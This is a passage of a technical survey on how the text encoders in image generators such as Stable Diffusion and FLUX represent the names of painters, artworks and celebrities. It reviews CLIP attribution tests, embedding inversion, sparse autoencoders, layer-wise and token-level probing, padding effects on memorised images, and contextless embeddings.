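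Strafforello, Soydaner and colleagues (2024), in *Have Large Vision-Language Models Mastered Art History?*, ran this test with painters' names in the sentence "this painting was made by [author]". CLIP picked the right painter out of 1,077 for 26.39% of the 24,421 paintings from WikiArt, an online collection, which is about 284 times the chance level. On JenAesthetics, a set of museum paintings by 405 artists, it picked the right artist for 36.23% of the paintings. It favoured Charles-François Daubigny, a landscape painter without a very pronounced style, more than any other artist in that set.

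Accuracy was much higher for famous works, rising to 63.27% on 147 mostly canonical works that art historians had chosen. An average over all painters is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on any one of them. A model with 26% accuracy overall could be right nearly every time about Monet and almost never about a minor illustrator.

CLIP chose the right style from WikiArt's 27 for only 24.57% of the paintings, slightly less often than it chose the right painter from 1,077. Art historians disagree about many of the style labels, which must explain some of the errors, but not ones like labelling the Mona Lisa "Minimalism". CLIP might still match the Mona Lisa to its title easily, because that mistake concerns the link between the picture and the names of styles.

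Style scores also depend on the list of styles, the images and the version of CLIP. In *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (2025), the best CLIP model ranked the correct style first in 45.7% of cases and among its top five in 83.1%.

The results for dates show why one should calculate chance accuracy from the actual data. CLIP placed 89.25% of a WikiArt subset in the right century, but random guesses from the same list of years reached 87.49%, because every painting in the subset dated from after 1900. CLIP did much better relative to chance on JenAesthetics, where it scored 51.02% against 18.66% for random guessing.

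*Exploiting CLIP-based Multi-modal Approach for Artwork Classification and Retrieval* (Baldrati, Bertini and colleagues, 2023) tested CLIP on individual works using NoisyArt, a collection of artwork photographs from the web. CLIP chose the right artwork out of 200 for 60.27% of the images, compared with 34.93% for the best earlier method. The texts were descriptions and metadata from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, rather than bare titles. If a description mentions folded hands or a hazy landscape, CLIP can match it to the picture without knowing the work's name. Baldrati and colleagues also warn that CLIP may have trained on some of the same images.

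Tests on people come closer to testing a bare name. Radford and colleagues had CLIP models match about 8,000 photographs from CelebA, a celebrity dataset, to names. CLIP ViT-L/14 was right for 59.2% with 100 candidate names, 43.3% with 1,000 and 42.2% with 2,000. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 names halves the chance level but lowers accuracy by only 1.1 points, so most of the correct names must have scored clearly higher than the alternatives. *Evaluating CLIP* (2021) also gives figures for three other CLIP models, which identified 37.4% to 39.5% of the faces with 1,000 names.

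| CLIP's task | Candidates | Chance | Correct | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painter of a WikiArt painting | 1,077 | 0.09% | 26.39% | Strafforello and colleagues |
| Painter of a JenAesthetics painting | 405 | 0.25% | 36.23% | Strafforello and colleagues |
| Style of a WikiArt painting | 27 | 3.7% | 24.57% | Strafforello and colleagues |
| Artwork, from a description | 200 | 0.5% | 60.27% | Baldrati and colleagues |
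| Celebrity in a photograph | 1,000 | 0.1% | 43.3% | Radford and colleagues |

In *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022) provide evidence on how often a name has to occur in the training data for CLIP to recognise the person. They trained their own CLIP models on 2.8 million image-text pairs plus captioned photographs of 100 celebrities, and left out another 100 celebrities as a control. They then tested up to 30 photographs of each person against 1,000 names in 21 sentence templates, and counted the person as recognised if the right name came out most often for at least one template.

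When the training data included 75 pictures of each added celebrity, the models recognised more than 95% of the added celebrities and less than 1.8% of those left out. With ten pictures of each, they recognised about two in three, and with a single picture, one of the models recognised 24.9%. This is the best evidence that a few captioned pictures are enough to link a name to a look, because the researchers controlled the training data. CLIP may therefore be able to recognise the work of an illustrator with a few dozen captioned pictures in its training data, though a style varies more from picture to picture than a face does.

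The study also tested public CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, a set of 400 million image-text pairs. The largest model recognised about three in five of the people who had 25 to 50 pictures in the set. None of the eight people missing from the data produced a false match, but with so few people, a true error rate of 31% would still give no errors about one time in twenty.

Paintings introduce another source of error because CLIP learned to read text in images. A signature in the corner or a museum label in the photograph can supply the answer, but both are easy to crop out before the test.

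### Which half of CLIP gets the credit

These scores depend on both the text encoder and the image encoder. Suppose the text encoder gave every painter an arbitrary vector, unrelated to how the paintings look. The image encoder, which is trained at the same time, could learn to map each painter's pictures to that painter's vector. The two encoders would then score perfectly on the matching test, even though the text encoder held only a label for each painter.

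CLIP's mistakes don't show whether its text encoder holds knowledge of the artists either. CLIP attributed nine of Picasso's paintings to Georges Braque, who painted similar Cubist pictures. An image encoder that confuses the two painters would produce this mistake even if the text encoder gave their names arbitrary vectors, so the mistake doesn't establish that the vectors are similar.

Some of the best-known evidence for CLIP's knowledge of people comes only from its image encoder, which Stable Diffusion does not include. Hintersdorf and colleagues recount that Gabriel Goh and colleagues found single neurons there that respond to one concept across many kinds of picture. One responds to pictures of Jesus Christ, crosses and crowns of thorns. *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus* (2022) compares such neurons to "concept cells" in the human brain,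 some of which respond to both a person's picture and their spoken name.

Some evidence suggests that the image encoder separates artworks better than text can identify them. *Harnessing Self-Supervised Features for Art Classification* (2026) reports that a linear classifier on image features did best on WikiArt's styles and genres, while matching against text prompts did poorly. Baldrati and colleagues trained a small classifier on CLIP's image vectors for the 200 artworks and reached 86.63%, compared with 60.27% from descriptions. The classifier had the advantage of training on pictures of those works, but the image vectors clearly held distinctions that the descriptions did not bring out.

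To test whether the text encoder itself holds knowledge of painters, one can replace its paired image encoder with one that never trained on captions, such as DINO. For each of several hundred painters, one averages the DINO vectors of their pictures, then fits a linear map from the name embeddings to these averages. One then applies the map to painters left out of the fitting and checks whether each name lands nearest to that painter's own pictures. The map could not work on new names if the name embeddings were arbitrary labels, so if it does work, and works better than a map from raw token vectors, the embeddings themselves contain information about how the paintings look.

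### Recovering the prompt from its vector

Another test runs the encoder backwards. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) defines the task as finding, for a given embedding $e$, the text

$$x^*=\arg\max_{x}\ \cos\big(E(x),e\big).$$

One can search for this text directly, or train a second network to write it out.

In *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) trained a large T5 model to reconstruct captions from the single vector that CLIP produces for each one. They trained it on the text of about three million web captions and tested it on 18,100 new prompts such as "a cat chasing a dog". It recovered 28.5% of the prompts word for word from the vectors of CLIP ViT-L/14, 13.2% from those of the smaller ViT-B/32, and 41.6% from those of SBERT, a sentence encoder trained only on text.

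A single vector can hold more than this. When Kamath and colleagues tuned a T5 encoder for the purpose, the decoder recovered 92.9%. CLIP therefore loses information because of its training objective. ViT-L/14 scored 81.8% on prompts like "an orange cat" but only 1.4% on ones like "a cat yawning and a brown dog", where the decoder has to work out which word belongs to which animal.

These prompts contain no names, and names make it likely that the decoder will guess missing words. A decoder that knows English can complete "Mona" to "Mona Lisa" even if the vector has lost the second word. Kamath and colleagues avoided such guesses by pairing nouns at random, as in "a crab lifting a rhino". The equivalent test for names is to mix first names and surnames at random and check whether the decoder recovers those as well.

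Recovering a name exactly shows only that the encoder distinguishes that name from others, so a wrong answer can be more informative. If the search returns "Leonardo portrait" for the vector of "Mona Lisa", the association must come from the encoder or from any language model that proposed the candidate texts, because neither word was in the prompt. Searching over random tokens, without a language model, leaves the encoder as the source.

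*Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) ran such a search on the vectors of CLIP ViT-L/14, starting from random tokens. The recovered text contained 34.4% of the original words in any order, or 46.4% when the encoder had extra training to withstand small changes in the text. Failing to recover a name is therefore poor evidence that the vector has lost it, because the search method may be at fault.

All of this concerns CLIP's single summary vector, so it matters most for FLUX.1. In Stable Diffusion 1, a word missing from the summary may still reach the generator through the vector at another token position.

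### T5 and language models

T5 has no image encoder, so it can't be tested by matching names to paintings. Aliases, probes and text recovery all work, but there is much less evidence for T5 than for CLIP. The description test by Kaplan and colleagues is the closest thing to a direct result, although T5's decoder may have contributed to it.

Strafforello and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about language models from LLaVA, which connects an image encoder to a language model. Adding the painter's name to the question raised LLaVA's accuracy on style from 38.79% to 49.68% on JenAesthetics and from 34.01% to 40.82% on the canonical works. The model must therefore link well-known painters to their periods. Accuracy on WikiArt fell from 30.36% to 27.12%, perhaps because the collection includes many painters who are little discussed online.

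Shown the WikiArt paintings, the same model named the right painter for only 0.47% of them and returned "unknown" for 47.9%. It seems to have contained facts about the names without linking them to pictures, as one would expect from an encoder trained mainly on text.

These results describe a complete language model that answers in words. An image generator instead receives vectors from inside the language model, computed before the language model generates any text. Even if the model can state who painted the Mona Lisa, the vector at "Lisa" may not contain that fact, so the vectors that the generator receives still need to be probed.

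### Sparse autoencoders

The tests so far require someone to decide in advance what to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* is a way to find out what an encoder's vectors contain without such a list. It is a small network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few building blocks, called features, out of a very large stock:

$$z=\text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(e-b)\big),\qquad \hat e=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b.$$

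Here $e$ is a vector from the text encoder and $b$ is a learned offset. TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat e$ as close to $e$ as possible. Since only $k$ features can be active at once, each tends to specialise, and one can often tell what a feature stands for by collecting the prompts that activate it.

*Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) applies this to the end-of-text vector in Stable Diffusion's encoders. For Stable Diffusion 1, it uses $k=32$ and 24,576 features, 32 times the number of dimensions in the vector. *SAEdit* (2025) does the same for T5, with the vectors at every token except padding. It uses the final layer's vectors because the diffusion transformer takes those as input.

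Tian, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing*, looked for features specific to individual people. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 57,000 texts. These included 200 celebrity names in 100 sentence templates each, 200 artist names in 35 templates each, and 30,000 ordinary image captions. For each of 50 celebrities, they collected the features that activated most strongly at any token of the name, and removed every feature that was also active for a list of other concepts. Then they scaled down the remaining features whenever one of the 50 names appeared, and generated images from the altered vectors.

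A face classifier no longer recognised any of the 50 people in the images, while its accuracy on 100 other celebrities stayed at the original model's 89.12%. Switching off the features of 100 artists lowered the CLIPScore of their images from 29.72 to 19.88, but the score for 100 other artists stayed at 29.02.

The perfect preservation is less remarkable than it looks, because a classifier first checks the autoencoder's reconstruction error to see whether a prompt contains a target. If it detects none, the original vector passes through unchanged, so the other celebrities would keep their faces even if the features overlapped badly. The autoencoder had also trained on those names. A fairer test used 10,000 real user prompts that it had not trained on, and the images changed only slightly.

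The result is only narrow evidence about knowledge. It shows that one can isolate and remove the encoder's representation of each of these names. A feature that only marks the presence of "Bill Clinton" would be enough for this, and training the autoencoder on the same name in 100 templates encourages it to form such a feature. Only shared features, such as one that responds to both Monet and Pissarro, could reveal facts, and the method deliberately discards them. A better test for our purposes would train the autoencoder on ordinary text, find a feature that responds to "Impressionism", and check whether it also responds to the names of Impressionists in prompts that don't mention the movement.

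### Steering a generator that never saw a caption

CLIP can also produce pictures, with the help of a generator that knows no names. In *CLIP-guided generation*, a program makes an image $x$, CLIP measures how well it fits the prompt $p$, and the program changes the image to raise the score

$$\cos\big(V(x),T(p)\big),$$

where $V$ is CLIP's image encoder and $T$ its text encoder. If the generator never trained on captions, anything in the picture that depends on an artist's name must come from CLIP.

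The simplest version of the method adjusts the image's pixels directly, without a generator. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that this gives mostly noise with ordinary CLIP models, and recognisable content only with models trained to resist small disturbances. The noise is *adversarial*, meaning that CLIP scores it highly but a person sees nothing recognisable in it. One remedy, used in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024), is to shift, rotate or recolour the image at random before each scoring. A picture of a bird still scores highly after these changes, but a pattern that depends on carefully tuned pixels usually doesn't. All versions of the method typically fail by producing adversarial images, so a bad picture does not show that CLIP lacks knowledge of the artist.

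*Generative Art Using Neural Visual Grammars and Dual Encoders* (Fernando, Eslami and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that can only draw strokes and had never trained on a picture. An image-text model similar to CLIP scored two drawings at a time against the prompt, and a mutated copy of the better one replaced the worse. This step was repeated 100,000 times. The paper's examples include drawings for the prompts "David Hockney" and "Takashi Murakami". The scoring model was the program's only source for either artist's style, although the look of the strokes came from the program itself.

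Gal, Patashnik and colleagues (2021), in *StyleGAN-NADA*, started from a more capable generator that had trained only on uncaptioned photographs, for example of faces. They kept one copy fixed and trained another so that the difference between their images pointed in the same direction as the difference between two texts:

$$\Delta T=T(p_{\text{target}})-T(p_{\text{source}}),\qquad \Delta I=V(x_{\text{trained}})-V(x_{\text{fixed}}),$$

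$$L=1-\frac{\Delta I\cdot\Delta T}{|\Delta I|\,|\Delta T|}.$$

The face generator learned to produce Pixar-like characters from the source text "photo" and the target text "3D render in the style of Pixar", without any example images. Gal and colleagues found that maximising the plain score led to adversarial images. Matching the direction makes such images harder to produce, because the same adversarial change would have to work for every image the generator can produce.

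The largest collection of evidence on artists comes from users of Disco Diffusion, a program in which CLIP steers a diffusion model that has no text input of its own. *Image Synthesis Style Studies*, a public catalogue last updated in August 2022, lists artist names and other style terms with example images and a verdict of "Yes", "No" or "Unsure" on whether the model recognised them. Each "Yes" for an artist under Disco Diffusion suggests that CLIP links that name to a visual style. But the verdicts are judgements of example images, and an invented name might also get a "Yes". According to the catalogue, the images do not represent the artists' actual work.

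Even a secure "Yes" credits the pair of encoders. During guidance, the prompt's vector $u=T(p)$ never changes, and the correction to the picture is

$$\nabla_x\cos\big(V(x),u\big)=J_V(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_v\cos(v,u)\Big|_{v=V(x)},$$

where $J_V(x)$ describes how the image encoder's output responds to each pixel. The text encoder's only contribution is $u$. If one replaced it with a table that stored the same vector for each name, every picture would come out the same. The image encoder determines which brushwork and colours bring a picture closer to $u$, and Stable Diffusion doesn't contain it.

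The catalogue also has verdicts for Stable Diffusion, so it is useful for choosing names to study. A name with "Yes" under Disco Diffusion and "No" under Stable Diffusion suggests that CLIP links the name to a style but the generator never learned to use that link. The reverse pattern suggests that the generator learned the style from its own training pictures and the text encoder did little more than pass on the name. Neither pattern is conclusive, because Disco Diffusion can combine several CLIP models, which may not include the one in Stable Diffusion.

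## Which layers and tokens carry a name

Most of the tests so far reduce a name to a single vector from the end of the encoder. But the encoder in Stable Diffusion 2 processes "Mona Lisa" in more than twenty layers, and the generator then receives 77 vectors, most of which can hold information about the name. To locate that information, researchers give the generator only an early layer's output, a single token's vector, or a set of vectors that carry nothing from the surrounding prompt, and look at the image it produces.

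Unlike tests without a generator, these experiments show what the generator can use. However, the look of the painting may still come from the generator's own weights.

### Drawing from an unfinished encoding

*Diffusion Lens* introduced a method of the same name. Let $h^l$ be the table of vectors after layer $l$ of an encoder with $L$ layers. Normally the last table, $h^L$, passes through a final layer norm, a step that puts each vector's numbers on a standard scale, and then goes to the generator. The Diffusion Lens sends an earlier table along the same route:

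$$I_l=\text{Diff}\big(\text{ln}_f(h^l)\big),\qquad l<L.$$

Here $\text{ln}_f$ is the final layer norm, $\text{Diff}$ is the generator and $I_l$ is the resulting image. If the vectors from layer 8 produce a picture of a kangaroo, the encoder has done enough by that layer for the generator to draw one. Without the layer norm, the images were meaningless. The method trains nothing, so it can't add facts about a name that neither the encoder nor the generator holds.

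The researchers applied it to Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has an OpenCLIP encoder, and to DeepFloyd IF, which has T5. They generated images from every fourth layer, with four seeds each. Ten annotators and GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that answers questions about images, judged what the images showed. The annotators had reference photographs for celebrities and rare animals, because few people could otherwise tell a gerenuk from another antelope.

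The main results cover only prompts for which every image from the last layer was correct. For names the model can draw, they therefore show how early in the encoder this becomes possible, but they don't show how many names the encoder holds.

The first comparison was between common animals, such as the kangaroo, and uncommon ones, such as the dik-dik. An animal counted as common if its Wikipedia page had about 1,500 views a day and uncommon if it had fewer than 800. In DeepFloyd, common animals appeared as early as layer 8 of 24, while uncommon ones appeared mostly in the top layers.

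The encoder may need more layers to retrieve a rarer concept. But rare names also tend to have more tokens, and combining tokens takes layers too. In the same study, single objects appeared between layers 4 and 16, and pairs of coloured objects only around layers 20 to 24. Separating the two explanations would require comparing rare and common names with the same number of tokens.

For uncommon animals in DeepFloyd, which uses a T5 encoder, images from successive layers showed first some animal, then one of the right class, such as a mammal, and finally the right species. With Stable Diffusion's CLIP encoder, the first meaningful image already seemed to resemble the final animal, and later layers mostly refined it. However, this contrast comes from inspecting examples, and the counts for Stable Diffusion follow a pattern similar to DeepFloyd's, so the evidence that CLIP retrieves names earlier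 than T5 is weak.

The researchers also tested 30 celebrities. They asked whether each image showed a person, whether the person had the right gender, whether the hair and clothing were typical of the celebrity, and whether the face was recognisable. Broad features appeared first, and recognisable faces appeared only in the final layers. If paintings behave the same way, images from successive layers should show a woman first, then an old portrait, and the Mona Lisa only near the last layer.

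The encoder may not retrieve facts in this order, though. A vector that is slightly off will still produce a man with roughly the right hair, but a specific face requires a vector close to the one the generator learned to associate with it. Broad features would then appear first even if every kind of information improved at the same rate.

The method is also less useful for little-known artists. The researchers used animals to compare common and uncommon names because the models could draw uncommon animals but not uncommon objects or celebrities. The models probably can't reproduce a minor illustrator's style either, and if the last layer doesn't produce the right style, there is no successful image to trace back through the layers.

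*Diffusion Lens* concludes that some knowledge is spread across layers, contrary to language-model research that places facts in specific layers. Causal tracing tests this conclusion more directly by restoring one internal state at a time.

### Vectors the generator never trained on

The generators in this study trained only on the encoder's final output. If a generator can't draw a tarsier from layer 8's output, the information may be missing at that layer, or it may be there in a form the generator can't use. A success shows that the information is present, so the encoder must have acquired it by the first layer from which the generator can draw the named subject, and possibly much earlier.

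*Intermediate Text Representation Guided Text-to-Image Generation for Enhancing One-and-Only Alignment* (Won, Yazdan Parast and colleagues, 2026) measured how unusual these inputs are by comparing the values in intermediate vectors with those in final ones. The Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, which measures how far the values in one must shift to match the other, was 0.20. The final layer norm reduced it to 0.05. The values therefore end up on about the right scale, but they may not be in the right coordinates, since shuffling a vector's coordinates would make it useless without changing the distribution.

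They also compared each layer's vectors directly with the final ones. In Stable Diffusion 2.1's encoder, the cosine similarity rose quickly over the first few layers and then levelled off, though they show this for only one prompt, about a purple Earth. If this holds generally, CLIP's vectors get close to their final form early, which would explain why early CLIP layers already produce good images. T5's vectors might keep changing form until much later. In that case, the encoders would differ in format, but both might retrieve names equally early. A separate probe for each layer could settle this, because each probe can adapt to its layer's format.

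Another way around the problem is to train the generator on intermediate layers from the start. *GRAN-TED* (2025) describes the version that recent work has found to be better than a single layer, an average over all $N$ layers after normalisation:

$$c_{\text{text}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{LayerNorm}(h_i).$$

The gain that Wang and colleagues measured with Mistral-7B came from this average. Intermediate layers must therefore hold information that a generator can learn to use but cannot get as easily from the last layer. Neither work tested whether that information includes names.

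### The knitted Mona Lisa

Won and colleagues did test names of artworks. They noticed that Stable Diffusion 3 draws the ordinary painting when the prompt is "Knitted Mona Lisa". Their explanation is that the encoder's last layer has lost much of the information about "knitted", while earlier layers still have it. They therefore add some of the first layer's output $c_h$ to the final output $c_f$:

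$$\tilde c=c_f+0.2\,c_h.$$

The generator receives $\tilde c$ during the early steps of noise removal, when the overall composition forms, and $c_f$ for the remaining steps. The method requires no training. With the modified vectors, Stable Diffusion 3 produced a knitted picture that was still recognisably the Mona Lisa.

For a larger test, they wrote 504 prompts that contradict the usual look of celestial bodies, landmarks and nine artworks, including *The Starry Night* and *Girl with a Pearl Earring*. They scored the images mainly with VQAScore, the question-answering measure. For artworks in unusual materials, the score rose from 0.657 to 0.756 in Stable Diffusion 3 and from 0.675 to 0.715 in Stable Diffusion 2.1. For prompts that transfer an artwork's style, such as "Starry-Night-style person", the score barely changed in Stable Diffusion 3 (0.733 to 0.736) but rose from 0.563 to 0.622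 in Stable Diffusion 2.1.

In another comparison, they replaced the final output with the first layer's output during the early steps, instead of adding the two. Stable Diffusion 3 still scored 0.706 on artworks in unusual materials, compared with 0.657 for the unmodified model. The generator can apparently use first-layer vectors to lay out a picture, even though they are unfamiliar to it. But it also had information from the encoder's final output, through the pooled vector in the early steps and in full in the later steps.

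Won and colleagues justify their method with the data-processing inequality, by which $c_f$ can't contain more information about the prompt than $c_h$ does. This is correct but doesn't explain the improvement, because by the same inequality the raw tokens contain at least as much information as any layer. A more plausible explanation is that the generator can use "knitted" more easily from the first layer's vectors. The addition might also weaken the effect of "Mona Lisa", giving the adjective more influence on the image. One could check this by running the plain prompt "Mona Lisa" with and without the addition and comparing both images with the painting.

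### One token for a whole name

Layers are only half of the question, because the generator also has to get the name from particular positions in the table. Kaplan and colleagues tested which positions matter. They encoded a complete prompt, kept the vectors $e_i$ at a chosen set of positions, and replaced the others with vectors $p_i$ from a prompt made only of padding:

$$\tilde e_i=m_i\,e_i+(1-m_i)\,p_i .$$

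Here $m_i$ is 1 at the chosen positions and 0 elsewhere. Because encoding comes first, the vector at one token can already contain information from its neighbours. The experiment used FLUX.1 Schnell, whose T5 encoder has no one-way mask, and tested 3,891 words and fixed expressions. A vision-language model judged whether each image showed the whole item.

For 89% of the items, at least one token was enough on its own to produce the item, while only 1.3% required several tokens together. Usually only one or two of an item's tokens worked, even when the item was long. Of the three tokens in "pelican", only "lic" produced a pelican. In "San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge", the vector at "gate" alone produced the bridge.

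The bridge is the clearest example of what the encoder does with a name. By itself, "gate" means something else, so the encoder must have added information from the rest of the name to that token's vector. FLUX.1 also receives CLIP's pooled vector, which could have helped if it still came from the full prompt. But the pooled vector can't have been enough on its own, because "pe" and "an" would then have produced pelicans too.

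Kaplan and colleagues next removed all the tokens that had failed individually. FLUX still correctly drew 98% of the prompts it had drawn correctly before, and its overall success rate rose from 84.1% to 87.6%. So the generator seems to lose almost nothing when it receives a name in one or two vectors.

No simple rule predicts which T5 token will carry a name. A classifier that compares a token's vector with its nearest neighbours identified redundant tokens with 92% precision, without generating an image for each one. For a single name like "Mona Lisa", trying every token is easier.

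Information can also flow between unrelated items. In 11% of cases, the vectors of one item produced an image containing another item from the prompt. For example, in "a pool next to a table", the vectors at "pool" produced a pool table. Kaplan and colleagues fixed 85% of such errors in a separate set of prompts by encoding the affected item alone and inserting its vectors into the full prompt. The same method helps when a painting's name works alone but fails in a long prompt. If the inserted vectors bring the painting back, the surrounding words had distorted the name during encoding.

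These percentages are weak evidence about art specifically, because the researchers left out the prompt categories for arts and styles. They also don't apply to CLIP. In SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL, 55% of items had no token that was enough by itself. When one was enough, it was usually the last, such as "square" in "times square", as expected with a one-way mask. The end-of-text vector alone produced an image that matched the whole prompt in 62% of cases, compared with 73% for the complete set of vectors.

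### The end-of-text and padding embeddings

Kim and No found an even more lopsided pattern in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They studied 458 prompts that make the model reproduce a specific training image almost exactly, whatever the seed. Most are captions or headlines, such as "Mothers influence on her young hippo". For each prompt, they changed some of the encoder's output vectors and compared the new image with the original using SSCD, a similarity score for detecting copies. They counted anything above 0.5 as a copy.

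| Change to the encoder's output | Similarity to the original image |
|---|---|
| End-of-text vector set to zero | 0.95 |
| Padding vectors replaced with the end-of-text vector | 0.85 |
| Prompt and end-of-text vectors replaced with the average padding vector | 0.50 |
| Prompt and padding vectors replaced with the end-of-text vector | 0.49 |
| Prompt vectors set to zero | 0.42 |
| Padding vectors set to zero | 0.07 |
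| End-of-text and padding vectors set to zero | 0.04 |

The generator still drew something with much the same structure as the original when the prompt's own vectors were removed, but it drew a different picture when the padding vectors were removed. Kim and No conclude that the prompt's vectors have minimal influence on memorised images. That is too strong, because the image made without those vectors scored 0.42, which is below their own threshold for a copy. The prompt's vectors clearly contribute, though less than the padding does.

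The padding has this effect because it repeats the end-of-text token. Each padding position can attend to the whole prompt, so its vector ends up nearly the same as the end-of-text vector, which is CLIP's summary of the prompt. The known memorised prompts all have fewer than 40 tokens, so the generator receives more than 30 near-copies of this summary. This also explains why removing the end-of-text vector alone changes so little.

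Setting vectors to zero is a crude test, however. In cross-attention, a zero vector produces a zero key and a zero value. The zero key gives a score of zero, which the softmax turns into a positive weight, so the position still takes a share of the attention but adds nothing to the output. Memorised prompts average about 15 to 20 tokens, which leaves 55 to 60 padding positions. Zeroing that many may disrupt the image regardless of what the vectors contained.

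A better experiment in the same study changed the padding token to an exclamation mark before encoding, so the generator received ordinary vectors at every position but not dozens of copies of the summary. The similarity to the original fell to 0.14, but the images still matched their prompts about as well as before, with a CLIPScore of 0.32. The repeated summary therefore seems necessary for an exact copy but not for the general content of the picture.

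Kim and No point out that Stable Diffusion 2.1 already pads with exclamation marks and rarely reproduces training images exactly. They consider the padding the main reason. But Stable Diffusion 2.1 also has a different encoder and a training set with fewer duplicates, so comparing versions can't isolate the padding's effect. Changing the padding within Stable Diffusion 1.4 is much better evidence.

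Their results contradict an earlier argument by Toker and colleagues that padding is unlikely to carry meaningful information when the text encoder stays frozen, at least for memorised images in Stable Diffusion 1.4. It is less clear whether the same is true of the Mona Lisa, because the painting appears in many photographs, crops and parodies, whereas each of these prompts leads to one particular file. One could test this by generating "a photo of the Mona Lisa" with both kinds of padding and comparing the results with the real painting.

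### A word before and after encoding

Earlier work on memorisation found that changing a single "trigger" word in a prompt can prevent the copy. This need not conflict with the small effect of the prompt's vectors, because the two experiments change very different amounts of information.

In Stable Diffusion 1, the prompt "a photo of the Mona Lisa" is encoded as 77 vectors, one per position, again assuming one token for each half of the name. Replacing "lisa" with "monkey" in the text can change 71 of them, because the position of "lisa", the end-of-text position and the 69 padding positions can all draw on that token. Setting the vector at "lisa" to zero after encoding the original prompt changes only that vector, so the other 70 can still contain the name.

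So a word can be decisive in the prompt even when the generator barely needs the vector at its position. Changing the text tests whether the model depends on the word at all, while changing a vector tests whether the generator depends on that particular copy of the information. If the model still produces the Mona Lisa after the vector at "lisa" is removed, the encoder may still be contributing to the name through the padding.

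T5 needs a separate analysis because information in it can also move from later tokens to earlier ones. The vector at "Mona" may therefore encode the whole name, so removing the vector at "Lisa" may have no effect.

### Removing the rest of the prompt

The experiments with single tokens show that encoders combine words. Spingarn and colleagues tested whether generators need this combined information. They replaced each token's vector with a *contextless embedding*, the average of that token's vectors over many unrelated sentences. Averaging removes the influence of any particular sentence and keeps what the vectors share, which is mainly the token's own meaning.

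They built three versions. In a *bag of tokens*, they average each token separately over all positions. This loses the identity of words that the tokeniser splits. "Housework" and "workhouse", for example, consist of the same two tokens. A *bag of words* corrects this by averaging the tokens of a split word only over sentences that contain the complete word. It still can't distinguish "a white box on a black box" from "a black box on a white box". The last version, a *bag of position-tagged words*, averages only over sentences in which the word has the same position as in the prompt. For word $w$ at position $p$, this gives

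$$\bar e(w,p)=\frac{1}{|S_{w,p}|}\sum_{s\in S_{w,p}}E(s)_p ,$$

where $S_{w,p}$ is the set of such sentences and $E(s)_p$ is the encoder's vector at position $p$ of sentence $s$. It works because an encoder's vectors also reflect a token's position, which the researchers could usually recover exactly from the vector.

The sentences came from two large sets of image captions. Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote more where a token occurred fewer than ten times or the tokeniser split a word. The positions after the prompt received the vectors of an empty text.

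The vision-language model Gemma 3 compared each contextless image with one made from the full vectors. The *non-inferiority rate* is the percentage of comparisons that favored the contextless image or showed no clear preference. The table gives these rates for the three prompt sets.

| Generator | Prompt set | Bag of tokens | Bag of words | Position-tagged words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | DrawBench | 42.3% | 59.2% | 62.8% |
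| Stable Diffusion 3 | GenEval | 43.9% | 68.7% | 68.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | MS-COCO | 46.4% | 49.9% | 70.5% |
| FLUX.1 Schnell | DrawBench | 39.2% | 41.4% | 55.9% |
| FLUX.1 Schnell | GenEval | 52.9% | 59.0% | 73.6% |
| FLUX.1 Schnell | MS-COCO | 55.1% | 57.0% | 64.9% |
| FLUX.2 Klein-4B | DrawBench | 31.0% | 40.8% | 54.0% |
| FLUX.2 Klein-4B | GenEval | 33.5% | 44.0% | 66.9% |
| FLUX.2 Klein-4B | MS-COCO | 43.0% | 56.8% | 66.5% |

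With position-tagged words, the contextless vectors were non-inferior to the full ones in about 65% of cases or more in six of the nine settings. This rate should be compared with the full vectors' own rate rather than with 100%, because the judge sometimes prefers the contextless image by chance or for good reason. The full vectors were non-inferior to the contextless ones in roughly 70% to 90% of cases for most settings, so the contextless vectors come fairly close.

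Some of the ties are uninformative. Gemma was instructed to report no preference if both images were poor, so a prompt that the image model can't draw counts as a success for the contextless version. GenEval's scoring avoids this problem because it checks for the requested objects. Position-tagged words lowered Stable Diffusion 3's GenEval score only from 66.0 to 63.9 and left FLUX.1 about level, at 70.7 compared with 70.4. FLUX.2 dropped from 82.3 to 71.3, mostly because it had more trouble with two objects or with matching attributes to objects. On a set of long, detailed prompts, the non-inferiority rate fell to 47.2% for Stable Diffusion 3 and 41.5% for FLUX.2, while FLUX.1, at 57.0%, stayed within its range on the other sets.

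Spingarn and colleagues conclude that these generators work out most of a prompt's linguistic structure themselves. The evidence supports this for phrases like "a red cube", at least in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1. The encoder's knowledge may still be needed, because the averaged vectors come from the trained encoder and keep whatever it holds about each word.

### Why U-Nets failed

The two U-Nets that Spingarn and colleagues tested, however, produced images unrelated to the prompts. With position-tagged words on DrawBench, the non-inferiority rate was 0.2% for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 4% for Stable Diffusion XL. The researchers infer that U-Nets rely on the encoder to interpret the prompt, while diffusion transformers can do this themselves.

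But these U-Nets also differ from the transformers in their encoders. They have only CLIP, and the end-of-text results for SDXL-Turbo show that a CLIP-based model depends heavily on the token positions after the prompt. Contextless embeddings remove the prompt's information from those positions. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 lose it there too, but they still have T5's vectors for the individual words. The collapse may therefore come partly from the encoder.

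To control for this, the researchers trained a small U-Net and a small diffusion transformer, each with 30 million parameters, on vectors from the same frozen T5 encoder. The training set had 10,000 images of 32 × 32 pixels, with captions such as "a red circle left of a blue square". With contextless vectors, the non-inferiority rate was 67.56% for the transformer and 26.27% for the U-Net.

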